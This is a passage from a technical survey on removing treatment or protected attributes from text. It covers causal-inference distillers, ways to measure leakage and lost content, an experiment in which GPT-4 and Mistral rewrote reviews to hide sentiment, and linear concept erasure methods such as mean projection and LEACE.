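The remaining method is iterative nullspace projection, which the researchers applied to word counts instead of a language model's embeddings. The number of rounds determines how strictly the method removes information. Early rounds should remove the treatment, but later ones can start to remove the confounder, because the confounder also predicts the treatment.

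Except for the similarity method, these distillers remove whatever best predicts the treatment, on the assumption that the treatment caused it. Daoud and colleagues call this assumption visibility. Researchers cannot test it on real data and have to judge whether it holds from their knowledge of the subject.

Daoud and colleagues tested the four methods on 1,000 batches of 10,000 documents, generated as in 2022. Moderate distillation generally gave less bias than lax or stringent distillation. At moderate settings, topic removal had almost no bias. The two passage methods had the next lowest bias, with nearly identical results, and nullspace projection had much more.

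However, topic removal's estimates varied more from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of 2.2 compared with 0.5 for the other methods. This variation matters because a real study has only one batch. A method's typical error is √(bias² + SD²), so topic removal would have a typical error of 2.2 even with no bias. A method with a standard deviation of 0.5 would do better as long as its bias stayed below about 2.1.

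The advice to distil moderately is also hard to apply to real documents, because researchers can't find the best setting by comparing estimates with the true effect, as they can in a simulation. A threshold that is moderate for one collection may be lax or strict for another.

### Deleting words and erasing every trace

Neubrander and colleagues also found that removing too much can be as bad as not adjusting at all. They studied treatments that are properties of the text itself, such as whether a product review is positive, rather than outside events such as an IMF programme. In 1,000 simulations with a true effect of 0.5, the unadjusted estimate was off by 0.110 on average.

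Weighting by propensities from the full text reduced this bias only to 0.090. On average, 99.98% of documents had propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9. Deleting the words that defined the treatment lowered the bias to 0.009 and the share of extreme propensities to 1.7%. LEACE, which erases all linear traces of a variable from a numerical representation, nearly eliminated the extreme propensities. But the bias returned to 0.110, because a confounder predicts the treatment and so LEACE had erased it too.

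Neubrander and colleagues then used about 13,500 real Amazon reviews with invented outcomes. They trained a language model with the sentiment words hidden so that it could not learn to rely on them. For a yes-or-no outcome, this reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029 when confounding was weak, and from 0.235 to 0.100 when it was strong. However, they kept only reviews whose sentiment words were all positive or all negative, and extracted the confounders from text in which those words were already hidden. The simulation therefore excluded the main risk with real documents, which is that hiding the words also removes confounders.

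### IMF programmes and child health

Daoud and colleagues also applied their distillers to real IMF documents, where the true effect is unknown. These were staff papers for the IMF's Executive Board, which often exceed 80 pages. The treatment was whether a country's IMF programme included at least one condition on public-sector employment. The outcomes were the percentages of children with each of four vaccinations and the percentage who died before age five. All the estimates also adjusted for country data such as income per person, debt and type of government.

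The table gives the approximate effects in percentage points.

| Outcome | Without text | With undistilled text | Lowest and highest after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis vaccination | +5 | +8 | +5 to +12 |
| Diphtheria vaccination | +5 | +7 | +5 to +10 |
| Meningococcus vaccination | +6 | +10 | +5 to +12 |
| Polio vaccination | +7 | +10 | +7 to +13 |
| Death before age five | 0 | −10 | −15 to −5 |

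The last column comes from a sensitivity analysis, which avoids choosing a single distiller or setting. Daoud and colleagues ran all four methods at many levels of stringency and with five vocabulary sizes, producing 291 versions of the text. They estimated the effects with each version and used the lowest and highest estimates from the largest vocabulary as bounds.

The pattern of estimates can also indicate leakage. When leakage was strong in the simulation, the estimates shifted at moderate settings and moved back at stringent ones. The IMF estimates showed little of this pattern, which Daoud and colleagues interpret as a sign of only minor leakage. Even the lowest estimates for vaccination were statistically distinguishable from zero. The mortality estimates are all below zero, but their confidence intervals include zero, so the study does not establish an effect on child deaths.

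These bounds cover only the estimates from the four methods, and the true effect may lie outside them. If all the methods leave the same trace of the treatment, or all delete the same evidence of political will, their estimates can be similar and still wrong. Daoud and colleagues acknowledge that stable estimates may mean either that little leakage occurs or that the treatment and the confounder are too entangled for the distillers to separate.

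The direction of the effects is another reason for caution. Daoud and colleagues cite earlier research that found public-sector employment conditions harm children by reducing the number of health workers, but their own estimates suggest that the conditions lead to more vaccinations and, less certainly, fewer deaths.

### Checks on real documents

In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) propose a test that can detect over-distillation when the true effect is unknown. The researcher predicts the treatment from the distilled text, and the outcome from the text and the treatment together. If the text still contains all the relevant information about the confounders, the errors of the two predictions should be unrelated. If distillation has deleted a confounder, that confounder affects both errors and can make them correlate.

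A correlation therefore shows that something is missing from the text, if the random variation in the outcome is unrelated to the treatment and the text. Finding no correlation does not prove that the text is complete. The test also cannot detect leakage, because when a text reveals the treatment perfectly, the treatment prediction has no errors for the outcome errors to correlate with.

Extreme propensities are not proof of leakage either. Zhang and Cai simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden confounder, and gave the propensity model many noisy indicators of that confounder. As they added indicators, more of the estimated propensities fell below 0.03 or above 0.97, even though the true propensities were moderate. A long document contains many such indicators, so it can produce extreme estimates without mentioning the treatment.

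Clinical trials sometimes provide an approximate true answer for real data. Trials suggest that the dose of proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, has no effect on gastrointestinal bleeding. *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment* (Wyss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed US medical records in which patients on high doses had 2.77 times the bleeding rate of those on low doses, probably because doctors give higher doses to patients with a history of worse bleeding. Adjusting for insurance data, other medical records, and words and word pairs from doctors' notes reduced the ratio to 1.38, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.97. Adding information from the notes moved the estimate further in the expected direction in two of the paper's three drug studies and made no difference in the third.

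Wyss and colleagues ranked the features by their correlation with the treatment, examined the top ones by hand, and excluded those that were not risk factors for the outcome. Their method did not rely on a visibility assumption. They wanted to remove variables that affect only the choice of drug, but the same check could also catch a phrase that reveals the prescription.

### From treatment effects to fairness

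Treatment leakage could also distort a study of discrimination. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an employer treats equally qualified men and women differently, and uses their résumés to measure qualification. If the résumés reveal gender almost perfectly, weighting may fail to balance the qualifications of men and women. If distillation deletes the qualifications along with gender, the auditor can no longer compare equally qualified people. Either error could hide discrimination or create the appearance of it.

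The simulations measured errors in an average effect across thousands of documents. They do not show how distillation would change a decision about one applicant, or how well a reader could still guess that applicant's gender.

The artificial documents were also easier to distil than most real ones. No paragraph covered both the treatment and the confounder, and each topic had strong keywords. The treatment paragraphs depended directly on the treatment, while the confounder paragraphs were only correlated with it, so the visibility assumption was almost certain to hold. Daoud and colleagues acknowledge that real documents may mix the two within a passage or express them through style.

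None of the four distillers can edit such a passage. The two passage methods can only keep or delete it, and the other two change numbers instead of words. In the nurse's reference, a passage method would have to keep or delete the whole sentence containing "warm and endlessly patient", whereas a language model could reword it. Daoud and colleagues did not test rewriting by a language model, so their simulations do not show whether it would separate the treatment from the confounder any better.

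## How leakage and lost content are measured

For real résumés and references, researchers measure how well someone can still guess the protected attribute from the rewritten text and how much of the other content survives. They use these measures because they don't know the true effect, whereas in a simulation they set the effect themselves and can compare an estimate with it.

The procedure that Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues used on product reviews works for any labelled collection:

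1. Label every text with the forbidden variable and with a second variable that should survive. Their 2,000 Amazon reviews had labels for sentiment and type of product.
2. Rewrite all the texts with the same instruction, including those that will train the classifiers.
3. Set aside a fifth of the texts for testing.
4. Train an attribute classifier on the remaining rewritten texts, and count how often it is right on the rewritten texts set aside.
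5. Train and test another classifier of the same kind on the originals.
6. Compare the two scores with each other and with chance, which is 50% for two equally common values.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the variable that should survive.

Ideally, the score for the forbidden variable falls to chance and the score for the other variable stays the same. This was possible in principle for these reviews because sentiment and product type were nearly unrelated, but it is impossible for gender and occupation in a collection where most nurses are women.

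### Retrained and frozen classifiers

A version of the test that takes less compute trains one classifier on the original texts and applies it to the rewritten ones without retraining. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes, 2026) calls someone who uses this classifier a static attacker, and someone who retrains it on processed texts an adaptive attacker.

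A frozen classifier can make a rewriter look successful when the rewriter has only replaced one clue to the protected attribute with another. Suppose referees write "warm" mostly about women, and a rewriter changes every "warm" to "considerate", a word that hardly appeared before. A classifier that relied on "warm" now does no better than chance. But "considerate" appears in exactly the references that used to contain "warm", so a classifier retrained on the rewritten references will easily learn to use it to predict gender.

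Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a language model disguise the style of nine frequent Google reviewers, then measured how well a frozen classifier and a retrained one could identify the reviewer. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of each author's texts that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right. The frozen classifier's score fell from 77 to 21 out of 100, but the retrained one reached 35. *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) attributes the advantage of retraining to the closer match between the training texts and the texts being classified.

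A frozen classifier, one that isn't retrained on the rewritten text, tests only whether a system trained on ordinary writing can still detect the attribute. An employer who runs rewritten résumés through an old screening model is in this situation until the model is retrained. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used frozen classifiers to study how polishing by language models weakens the link between people's writing and their personal traits. A drop in such a classifier's score can't show that the traits are unrecoverable. The same caution applies to *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021), which deleted up to 40,000 predictive features from résumés without retraining the classifier.

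### Other choices that change the answer

The amount of leakage detected depends heavily on the type of classifier. Parasurama and Sedoc removed names, gendered words and hobbies from résumés and tried to predict gender from the rest. A classifier using averaged word embeddings reached an AUC of 0.68, one using word counts reached 0.75, and BigBird, a language model for long documents, reached 0.82 after they fine-tuned it for the task. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues used a linear classifier on averaged embeddings, so a fine-tuned model might well have found more sentiment in their rewritten reviews.

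Linear classifiers can miss attributes that show only in combinations of features. Suppose references for women mention either family or leadership but not both, while references for men mention both or neither, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither topic predicts gender by itself, so logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, gives them no weight and does no better than guessing. A nonlinear classifier can learn the rule and classify every reference correctly.

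Accuracy misleads when one group is larger. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied letters of which 69% were for men. After they masked the most gendered words and retrained their classifiers, one classifier's accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, while the average of its success rates for men and women fell from 56% to 50%. Always answering "male" would produce both of the later scores, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that masking made gender easier to guess.

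AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the classifier ranks people, not on whether it favours one answer. An AUC far below 0.5 also indicates leakage. In the study by Duong and colleagues, the editor that swapped sex cues produced text with an AUC of 0.18, which indicates as much leakage as 0.82 because exchanging the labels turns one into the other. The swapped text was the most private of eight versions when measured by the model's accuracy in guessing the patient's sex, but sixth when measured by the distance of AUC from 0.5.

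Texts from the same source should all go into either the training set or the test set. If a referee has written ten letters for women and the classifier trains on nine of them, it may classify the tenth correctly from the referee's style, which would look like a remaining trace of the applicant's gender. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes a split that keeps each author's reviews together, and studies of medical records can do the same with each patient's records.

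Finally, some of the leakage may come from content that the reader is supposed to have. A classifier given applications for many jobs can guess gender by separating nurses from engineers, but an employer filling one post compares only applicants for that post. Parasurama and Sedoc therefore calculated AUC among applicants for the same job. With nothing removed, AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.88 across all jobs, so most of the gender signal in those résumés did not come from the choice of job. They also paired each man with a woman who had the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. This check is close to the conditional definition of distillation, which allows the text to reveal gender only through occupation.

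### From accuracy to information

An attribute with two equally common values carries one bit of information. Fano's inequality converts a classifier's error rate *e* into a minimum for how much of that bit the text reveals:

I(*Z*; *d*(*W*)) ≥ 1 − h(*e*), where h(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

To see why, suppose someone knows the classifier's guess. To find out the attribute, they only need to learn whether the guess is right, and their uncertainty about that is at most h(*e*) bits. Someone who has the whole text can be no more uncertain about the attribute, because the guess was computed from the text.

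Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues' classifiers predicted sentiment with an accuracy of 0.885 on original reviews and 0.757 on the most successfully rewritten ones. The original reviews therefore reveal at least about 0.49 bits about sentiment, and the rewritten ones at least about 0.20 bits. Because both figures are minimums, the difference between them is not the amount of information removed. The original reviews probably reveal much more than 0.49 bits, since people can usually tell from a review whether the customer was pleased.

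A classifier that does no better than guessing has an error rate of 50%, and the formula then gives a minimum leakage of zero. Leakage is at least zero for every text, including one that reveals the attribute completely, so this result does not prove that the attribute is gone. A larger classifier, or one trained on more data, might still detect it. Since every classifier gives only a minimum, it makes sense to try several and judge the rewriter by the most successful one.

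Small test sets also make leakage estimates uncertain. With 400 test texts, as in the sentiment study, random guessing scores between 45% and 55% in 95% of tests. A score of 55% is therefore compatible with no leakage, but if the true accuracy is 55%, acceptance rates could differ by 10 percentage points between groups. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way takes about 10,000 test texts.

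Measuring leakage in bits can also make it look harmless. The accuracy of the better gender classifier in *Bias in Bios* implies a minimum leakage of only 0.10 bits, but it allows a 36-point gap in acceptance rates. The possible gap is more informative for questions of fairness.

### Asking a language model to guess

A language model can guess the attribute from a single document, without the many labelled texts that a trained classifier needs, and can use general knowledge that a small classifier lacks. In an example from *Beyond PII* (2025), a writer remarks that people respected "me driving them around more" after the writer turned 30, and a model infers that the writer drives a taxi. A language model is the right judge when the risk comes from a reader with broad knowledge and no training on the collection, such as a chatbot that an employer asks about one applicant.

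Recent research on text sanitisation, the removal of personal information before sharing a document, relies heavily on such judges. The older measure was recall, the share of identifying passages that a tool masks. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, object that recall counts every item equally, although an exact date of birth identifies a person far better than their gender does. They had a language model try to recover personal information from texts processed by 12 anonymisation tools, and found that most tools barely reduced the risk from information the text only implied.

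*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested anonymization tools by having a model guess 15 kinds of personal information about everyone mentioned in court judgments and online texts. Even when tools masked over 90% of the identifying passages, the share of information that the model could no longer infer was sometimes as low as 33%. Using two other models as the judge hardly changed the ranking of the tools.

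Duong and colleagues also varied the judge, and their results were less stable. Changing the judge model altered the conclusion in 124 of 504 comparisons between edited texts. In 119 of these, a difference gained or lost statistical significance, and the ranking reversed in only five. One reversal concerned whether rewriting court judgments hides more than blacking out words in them. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) recommends testing with several attacking models before releasing a text.

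A language model can also fail to guess a protected attribute for reasons unrelated to privacy. Duong and colleagues found that the model often answered according to the order of the options, so they averaged over both orders. In court judgments that named several people, it guessed the sex of the first person named almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. For the others the AUC was 0.32, because it tended to assign them the first person's sex. Pooling the results for everyone gave an AUC of 0.53, which looks like successful removal even though nobody had yet edited the sex cues.

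Running the judge on the original texts is a useful check, because if it can't guess the attribute from those, its failure on the rewritten texts isn't evidence that the rewriting removed the attribute. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026), unedited texts received privacy scores close to zero. A judge that wasn't trained on the collection may also miss statistical patterns, such as the use of *Fachkraft* in the German résumés. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* reports that prompted models were worse than trained classifiers at inferring personal traits from writing.

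### Human readers and decision systems

If a person will make the decision, human readers are the appropriate judges of leakage, though they often miss what a classifier finds. In the user study for *ALTER* (2019), a tool that helps people rewrite text, two people and a classifier guessed the writer's gender for 300 sentences from Yelp reviews. The people did worse, since sentences such as "the food is delicious" gave them no clues. The researchers suspected that quirks of the dataset had helped the classifier.

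Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers may pick up traces that mean nothing to a human reader, and they recommend also asking people to guess the attribute's original value. These traces are a reason to doubt that classifier scores measure anything that matters for fairness, because if a recruiter cannot notice that women's references contain slightly more commas, the commas cannot influence the recruiter.

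Traces of gender that a person wouldn't notice can still matter, because automated screeners are themselves classifiers. If an employer trains one on past decisions that favoured men, any trace of gender helps it reproduce those decisions. This argument is convincing for screeners trained on the same kind of text. It is weaker for a general chatbot, which has had no chance to learn how comma use relates to gender in this employer's references, and it doesn't apply where only people read the text.

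The most direct test is to run the decision system on the rewritten texts and compare its decisions across groups. An employer who wants to know whether this year's screener treats men and women differently should use this test, because an attribute classifier only shows what some system could do. The result holds only for the system tested, so anyone who publishes a collection of the texts or expects to replace the screener also needs the attribute classifier.

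The test must also use exactly what the system receives. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that summarises hospital notes so that one of its internal vectors revealed almost nothing about a patient's recorded race. Race remained much easier to predict from a second vector, the average over all the words of the input. A hospital that tested only the first vector but passed the second to another program would miss this leakage.

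### Measuring what was kept

Task accuracy measures whether a classifier can still predict something useful from the processed text. Meisenbacher and colleagues, for example, wanted to hide the gender of Trustpilot reviewers but keep the sentiment of their reviews, so they trained a sentiment classifier on the altered reviews. This measures the loss for one known use but is weak evidence about other uses, especially when the labels are broad. A classifier can still recognise a software review after it has lost the detail that the program slowed the computer down.

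Embedding similarity compares the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts, usually by cosine similarity, and needs no labels. Khan and colleagues warn that the score can stay high when a rewrite drops names and technical terms, so they added a measure that gives more weight to rare words. Removing the attribute also lowers the score, so a rewrite that removes only the attribute will usually score below an unchanged copy of the text.

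Edit distance measures how much of the wording has changed. In the study by Duong and colleagues, an editor based on word lists changed 1.3% of the characters in medical cases, and a language-model anonymiser changed 51.7%. The anonymiser also kept about a third less content, measured by how many of the original sentences still followed from the new text. But edit distance is generally a poor guide to changes in meaning, because deleting "not" removes only three letters but reverses what a sentence means, and a faithful paraphrase may change every word.

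Factual checks come closest to measuring what a reader of a reference needs. *Privasis* (2026) describes a test in which a language model answers questions about the facts that should remain. A rewrite succeeds only if all of those facts survive and none of the targeted ones can be recovered. For the nurse's reference, the questions might be how long she led the night nurses, on what kind of ward, and by how much medication errors fell. The rewritten version would fail the question about the ward. To catch the invented "calm under pressure", the checker must also verify that the original supports each statement in the new text.

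Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations*, applied a similar idea to financial documents that organisations exchange to answer each other's questions. A system's answers scored 86% for faithfulness with the original documents, 83% with their rewriting method, and 72% to 75% with tools that replace names and numbers with placeholders. Masking changes few words, but the answer may depend on some of them.

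Content measures also need checking. Duong and colleagues asked three language models to judge how much content remained after editing, and included unedited texts as a control. Two of the three models failed the control.

Some researchers combine privacy and content in a single score, such as relative gain, which is the share of content kept minus the share of the attacker's success that remains. In Khan and colleagues' test on blog posts, a method that adds random noise to the text scored highest. It had a similarity of 0.59 and cut the attacker's F1 score from 66 to 7, for a gain of 0.48, but its output was close to unreadable. Khan and colleagues' own method, which produced fluent text, scored 0.31. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that average gains rose as they weakened the privacy protection. Reporting leakage and content separately avoids both problems.

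### The paraphrase control

A language model changes a text's style whenever it rewrites it, even if the instruction does not mention the attribute. To separate this effect from deliberate removal, Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues also asked the same models to paraphrase each review without changing its meaning, and ran the same classifiers on the paraphrases. The difference in classifier results between originals and paraphrases measures the effect of rewriting alone, and the difference between paraphrases and distilled texts measures what the instruction to remove the attribute added.

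Khan and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. The table gives the F1 scores of frozen classifiers at naming the author.

| Text | Nine Google reviewers | Ten bloggers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 66 |
| Plain paraphrase | 29 | 37 |
| Rewritten to hide the author's style | 21 | 26 |

Plain paraphrasing, shown in the middle row, accounts for 47 points of the 56-point drop for the reviewers. Without that row, a reader would credit the whole drop to the style instructions. Some of the drop may also be due to the frozen classifier, which had never seen text in the language model's style, so the paraphrasing control works best with a classifier retrained separately on each version of the text.

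The control is just as useful for explaining lost content. If the paraphrases also leave out the children's ward, the loss comes from the model's rewriting in general. If only the distilled texts leave it out, the model probably treated the ward as a clue to gender.

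## Models and people removing sentiment from product reviews

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues believe their 2024 experiment was the first systematic test of whether a language model can remove a variable from text when simply asked to. They deliberately chose a hard case, since sentiment usually appears throughout a product review and cutting one sentence won't remove it. The best model reduced their classifier's advantage over guessing by only about a third.

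### The reviews and the prompts

The 2,000 Amazon reviews covered books, music, cameras, health products, DVDs and software. Always guessing the most common answer would be right about 51% of the time for sentiment, since just over half the reviews were positive, and 17.8% of the time for topic. The researchers used topic to represent everything in a review other than sentiment, so the prompts told the models to keep all other information but did not mention topic.

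The models tested were GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, a small open model that runs on consumer hardware. Besides the paraphrase control, each model received a few-shot prompt and a two-step chain. The few-shot prompt included three neutral rewrites as examples. The chain had the model list the passages that express sentiment and then rewrite the review, with three example lists provided.

The example rewrites in the few-shot prompt were flawed. One replaced a customer's complaint that most of an album was filler with a false statement that the customer didn't know those songs as well. Another left out a customer's complaints that a beading book had simplistic directions and tiny diagrams, but still described two rival books as "great". A model that imitated these examples would omit facts, invent others and leave in some sentiment. The second step of the chain contained no example rewrites, which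 may partly explain why it worked better.

The chain can also fail when the model identifies a passage as carrying sentiment in the first step but doesn't remove it in the second. In the complaint about the security program, GPT-4 listed the customer's plan to return the product as one of nine passages that carried sentiment, but kept it in the rewrite. The plan is also a fact about the customer's intentions, and the prompt asked the model to keep such facts.

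### Results

The table gives the accuracy of the retrained classifiers, from the most sentiment detected to the least, with 95% intervals.

| Version of the reviews | Sentiment accuracy | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, paraphrase | 0.899 ± 0.034 | 0.951 ± 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B, paraphrase | 0.891 ± 0.037 | 0.951 ± 0.024 |
| Original | 0.885 ± 0.035 | 0.946 ± 0.026 |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 0.877 ± 0.023 | 0.951 ± 0.015 |
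| Mistral 7B, two-step chain | 0.841 ± 0.039 | 0.953 ± 0.023 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 0.824 ± 0.045 | 0.955 ± 0.024 |
| Human editors, two steps (152 reviews) | 0.800 ± 0.145 | 0.842 ± 0.165 |
| GPT-4, two-step chain | 0.757 ± 0.044 | 0.945 ± 0.023 |
| Mean projection (edits embeddings) | 0.524 ± 0.054 | 0.946 ± 0.026 |

Mistral's few-shot rewrites revealed almost as much sentiment as the original reviews. The chain removed more sentiment than the few-shot prompt with both models, although the intervals overlap. Paraphrasing alone removed no detectable sentiment, so the improvement with GPT-4 came from the instruction to be neutral. The 1.4-point increase when GPT-4 paraphrased is well within the margin of error, so it is only weak evidence for Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues' suggestion that paraphrasing may amplify sentiment.

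By the 2*a* − 1 formula, an accuracy of 75.7% means that a decision rule using GPT-4's best rewrites could still accept positive and negative reviews at rates 51 percentage points apart. With the original reviews, the gap could be 77 points.

### The human editors

Three people followed the same two steps as the models, listing the sentiment passages and then rewriting the review. They edited only 152 reviews, and a fifth were set aside for testing, so the accuracy of 0.800 comes from about 30 texts and has a wide interval, from 0.655 to 0.945. The interval excludes 0.5, so the editors left some sentiment in the text. But it includes both GPT-4's best result and the score for untouched reviews, so the experiment cannot show whether people did better or worse than GPT-4, or whether their edits removed any sentiment.

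The small sample also affected training, because the classifier for the human rewrites learned from only about 120 reviews, while those for the model rewrites learned from 1,600. A classifier trained on so few examples will usually miss patterns that one trained on more data would find, so the human rewrites may contain more sentiment than 0.800 suggests. The small training set could also explain why topic accuracy fell to 0.842, even if the editors removed nothing about the products. Training a classifier on the original versions of the same 152 reviews would have separated the effect of the small training set from the effect of the editing, but the paper reports no such comparison.

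### Whether sentiment can be separated from content

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues infer that sentiment and content may be only partly separable in these reviews, because both models and people failed to separate them. But the result shows only that these two models and three people did not do it. The flawed examples and the conflict between "completely neutral" and "keep all other information" could explain part of the failure.

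The experiment's own measures cannot show that sentiment and topic are impossible to separate. Suppose an editor replaced every review with the name of its product category. The topic classifier would be right every time, and the sentiment classifier would do little better than guessing, because sentiment and topic were nearly unrelated in this collection. By those two scores, the separation would be almost perfect, even though the result would be useless to anyone who wanted to know what the customer wrote.

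The individual reviews support the inference better. A review that says a program slows down the computer is probably negative, so the rewriter has to hide that fact or reveal the sentiment. For this reason, Daoud and colleagues use sentiment as an example of a variable that an editor cannot isolate to particular passages. It is unknown how much of the 75.7% sentiment accuracy remaining after GPT-4's rewrites comes from such facts and how much comes from careless editing. A researcher could find out by listing the facts that each rewrite must keep, then measuring how far sentiment accuracy falls as the list gets shorter.

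### From sentiment to gender or race

Sentiment may be harder to remove than a protected attribute, because the main purpose of a review is to express an opinion. A job reference has purposes other than conveying gender, and much of its information about gender is in names, pronouns and a few nouns that an editor can replace. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues make the same point about names and addresses.

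Sentiment is also easier to remove because people and models know what it looks like, and the first step of the chain depends on this knowledge. A model asked to list the gender clues in a German résumé would probably find the pronouns but miss *Fachkraft*, which reveals gender only through a statistical pattern. Protected attributes are also often correlated with the task signal, whereas sentiment was not in this experiment. The 75.7% figure therefore can't be used to predict whether the result for gender or race would be higher or lower.

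### Newer models

GPT-4 and Mistral 7B date from 2023 and early 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced them. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. A few later studies had models neutralise sentiment or hide personal attributes, but none combined an instruction to remove the variable with a retrained classifier and a check on other content.

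*ConspEmoLLM-v2* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite tweets about conspiracy theories in a neutral tone. A ready-made sentiment model then scored the tweets from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), and the neutral versions scored higher on average than the originals. The higher average shows that GPT-4o changed the tone in the intended direction, but not that it hid the original sentiment. If every tweet's score rose by 0.2, the tweets that were originally most negative would still have the lowest scores.

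*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) used a design that would suit a leakage test well. The researchers had a language model write positive, negative and neutral versions of each news article in a test set, then had it neutralise all three. If neutralising works perfectly, no classifier can tell which version a neutralised article came from. The study instead measured how neutralising affected the detection of fake news. Anyone who runs the leakage test could also ensure that no model classifies a text it has rewritten, a precaution taken in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which studied whether polishing by language models hides an author's native language.

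Studies suggest that personal attributes are hard to remove from text. In *Beyond PII*, people and software tools tried to rewrite comments so that a model could not infer personal information from them. ChatGPT was the most effective, but succeeded on only half of the texts. Rescriber, a tool made for this purpose, succeeded on 24% when it replaced passages with placeholders and on 12% when it made them vaguer. One participant tried to hide a writer's education by deleting "career-wise" from a comment about an MBA, but left "MBA" in.

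In the medical cases studied by Duong and colleagues, a language model guessed patients' sex with an AUC of 0.89 from text that had only undergone standard de-identification. The AUC fell to 0.73 when a language-model anonymiser from 2026 rewrote the text. An editor that replaced words from a fixed list with broader terms lowered it about as much, to 0.72. The model guessing sex was not trained on the rewritten texts, so these results are not comparable with the 75.7% for sentiment.

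### How mean projection works

Mean projection, which edits embeddings instead of words, did far better than any rewriter, reducing sentiment accuracy to 0.524 with no loss of topic accuracy. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a simpler alternative to iterative nullspace projection.

The method first averages the embeddings of each group, such as positive and negative reviews. Let δ be the difference between the two averages. It then removes from every embedding *x* the component along δ:

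*x* − [(δ·*x*) / (δ·δ)] δ.

Afterwards the two groups have the same average embedding.

Iterative nullspace projection instead removes the direction a classifier finds. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the method, explains that one round is rarely enough because several directions can each reveal part of the attribute. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that the usual classifier chooses its direction from the cases nearest the boundary between the groups and ignores most of the others, while the averages used in mean projection include every case. In their experiment on word embeddings, one mean projection achieved what took 10 to 15 rounds of iterative nullspace projection.

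A few extreme cases can distort an average, so they also proposed a version that uses a kind of median and has better worst-case guarantees. This version takes too long to compute for ordinary embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the averages in practice.

### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why equal averages matter. A linear classifier cannot learn anything about an attribute from embeddings *X* if and only if every group has the same average embedding:

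E[*X* | *Z* = *z*] = E[*X*] for every group *z*.

A linear classifier gives each text a score *b* + *w*·*x*, so a group's average score is the score of its average embedding. If the groups have the same average embedding, they therefore have the same average score. Logistic regression and similar methods are trained with a convex loss, so any spread of scores around a group's average can only increase the expected loss. The best such a classifier can do is ignore the text and give everyone the same score.

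Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. For an attribute with two values, it can be written as

*x* − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ,

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the embedding vary together (and which this formula assumes is invertible). Like mean projection, LEACE moves each embedding along δ, but by a different amount.

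A small example shows how mean projection and LEACE differ. Suppose the first number in an embedding is sentiment (+1 or −1) plus review length, and the second is length alone. Length is measured from the average and is unrelated to sentiment. A positive review with length 3 has the embedding (4, 3). Mean projection sets the first number to zero, producing (0, 3). LEACE uses the second number to identify the length in the first, subtracts only the sentiment, and produces (3, 3). A newly trained classifier can recover length from either version, so LEACE's smaller change helps mainly when an existing system has to use the edited embeddings without retraining.

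LEACE also removes fewer dimensions than iterative nullspace projection. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to try to erase 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a language model's embeddings. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left detectable traces.

### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example, family and leadership each appear in half of the references for each gender. If the embedding is just two yes-or-no numbers, one for each topic, the averages are already equal for both genders. LEACE therefore changes nothing, and a nonlinear classifier can still identify every applicant's gender.

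Real embeddings can also keep information that a nonlinear classifier detects and a linear one misses. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied mean projection to word embeddings, a linear classifier identified a word's gender correctly only 34% of the time, about as often as guessing among masculine, feminine and neutral would. A nonlinear classifier was right 81.6% of the time after mean projection and 85.0% after iterative nullspace projection.

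Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute, without damaging the embedding, is computationally infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Later nonlinear methods, such as the one by Simai and colleagues, come close to doing this only against the classifiers their developers tried.

Even for linear rules, equal average scores do not guarantee demographic parity. Suppose that after erasure a linear screening rule gives every woman a score of 5, while half the men score 0 and half score 10. Both groups average 5, but an employer who accepts everyone above 6 will take half the men and none of the women. The guarantee covers average scores and classifiers trained with a convex loss, whereas hiring decisions depend on who passes a cut-off.

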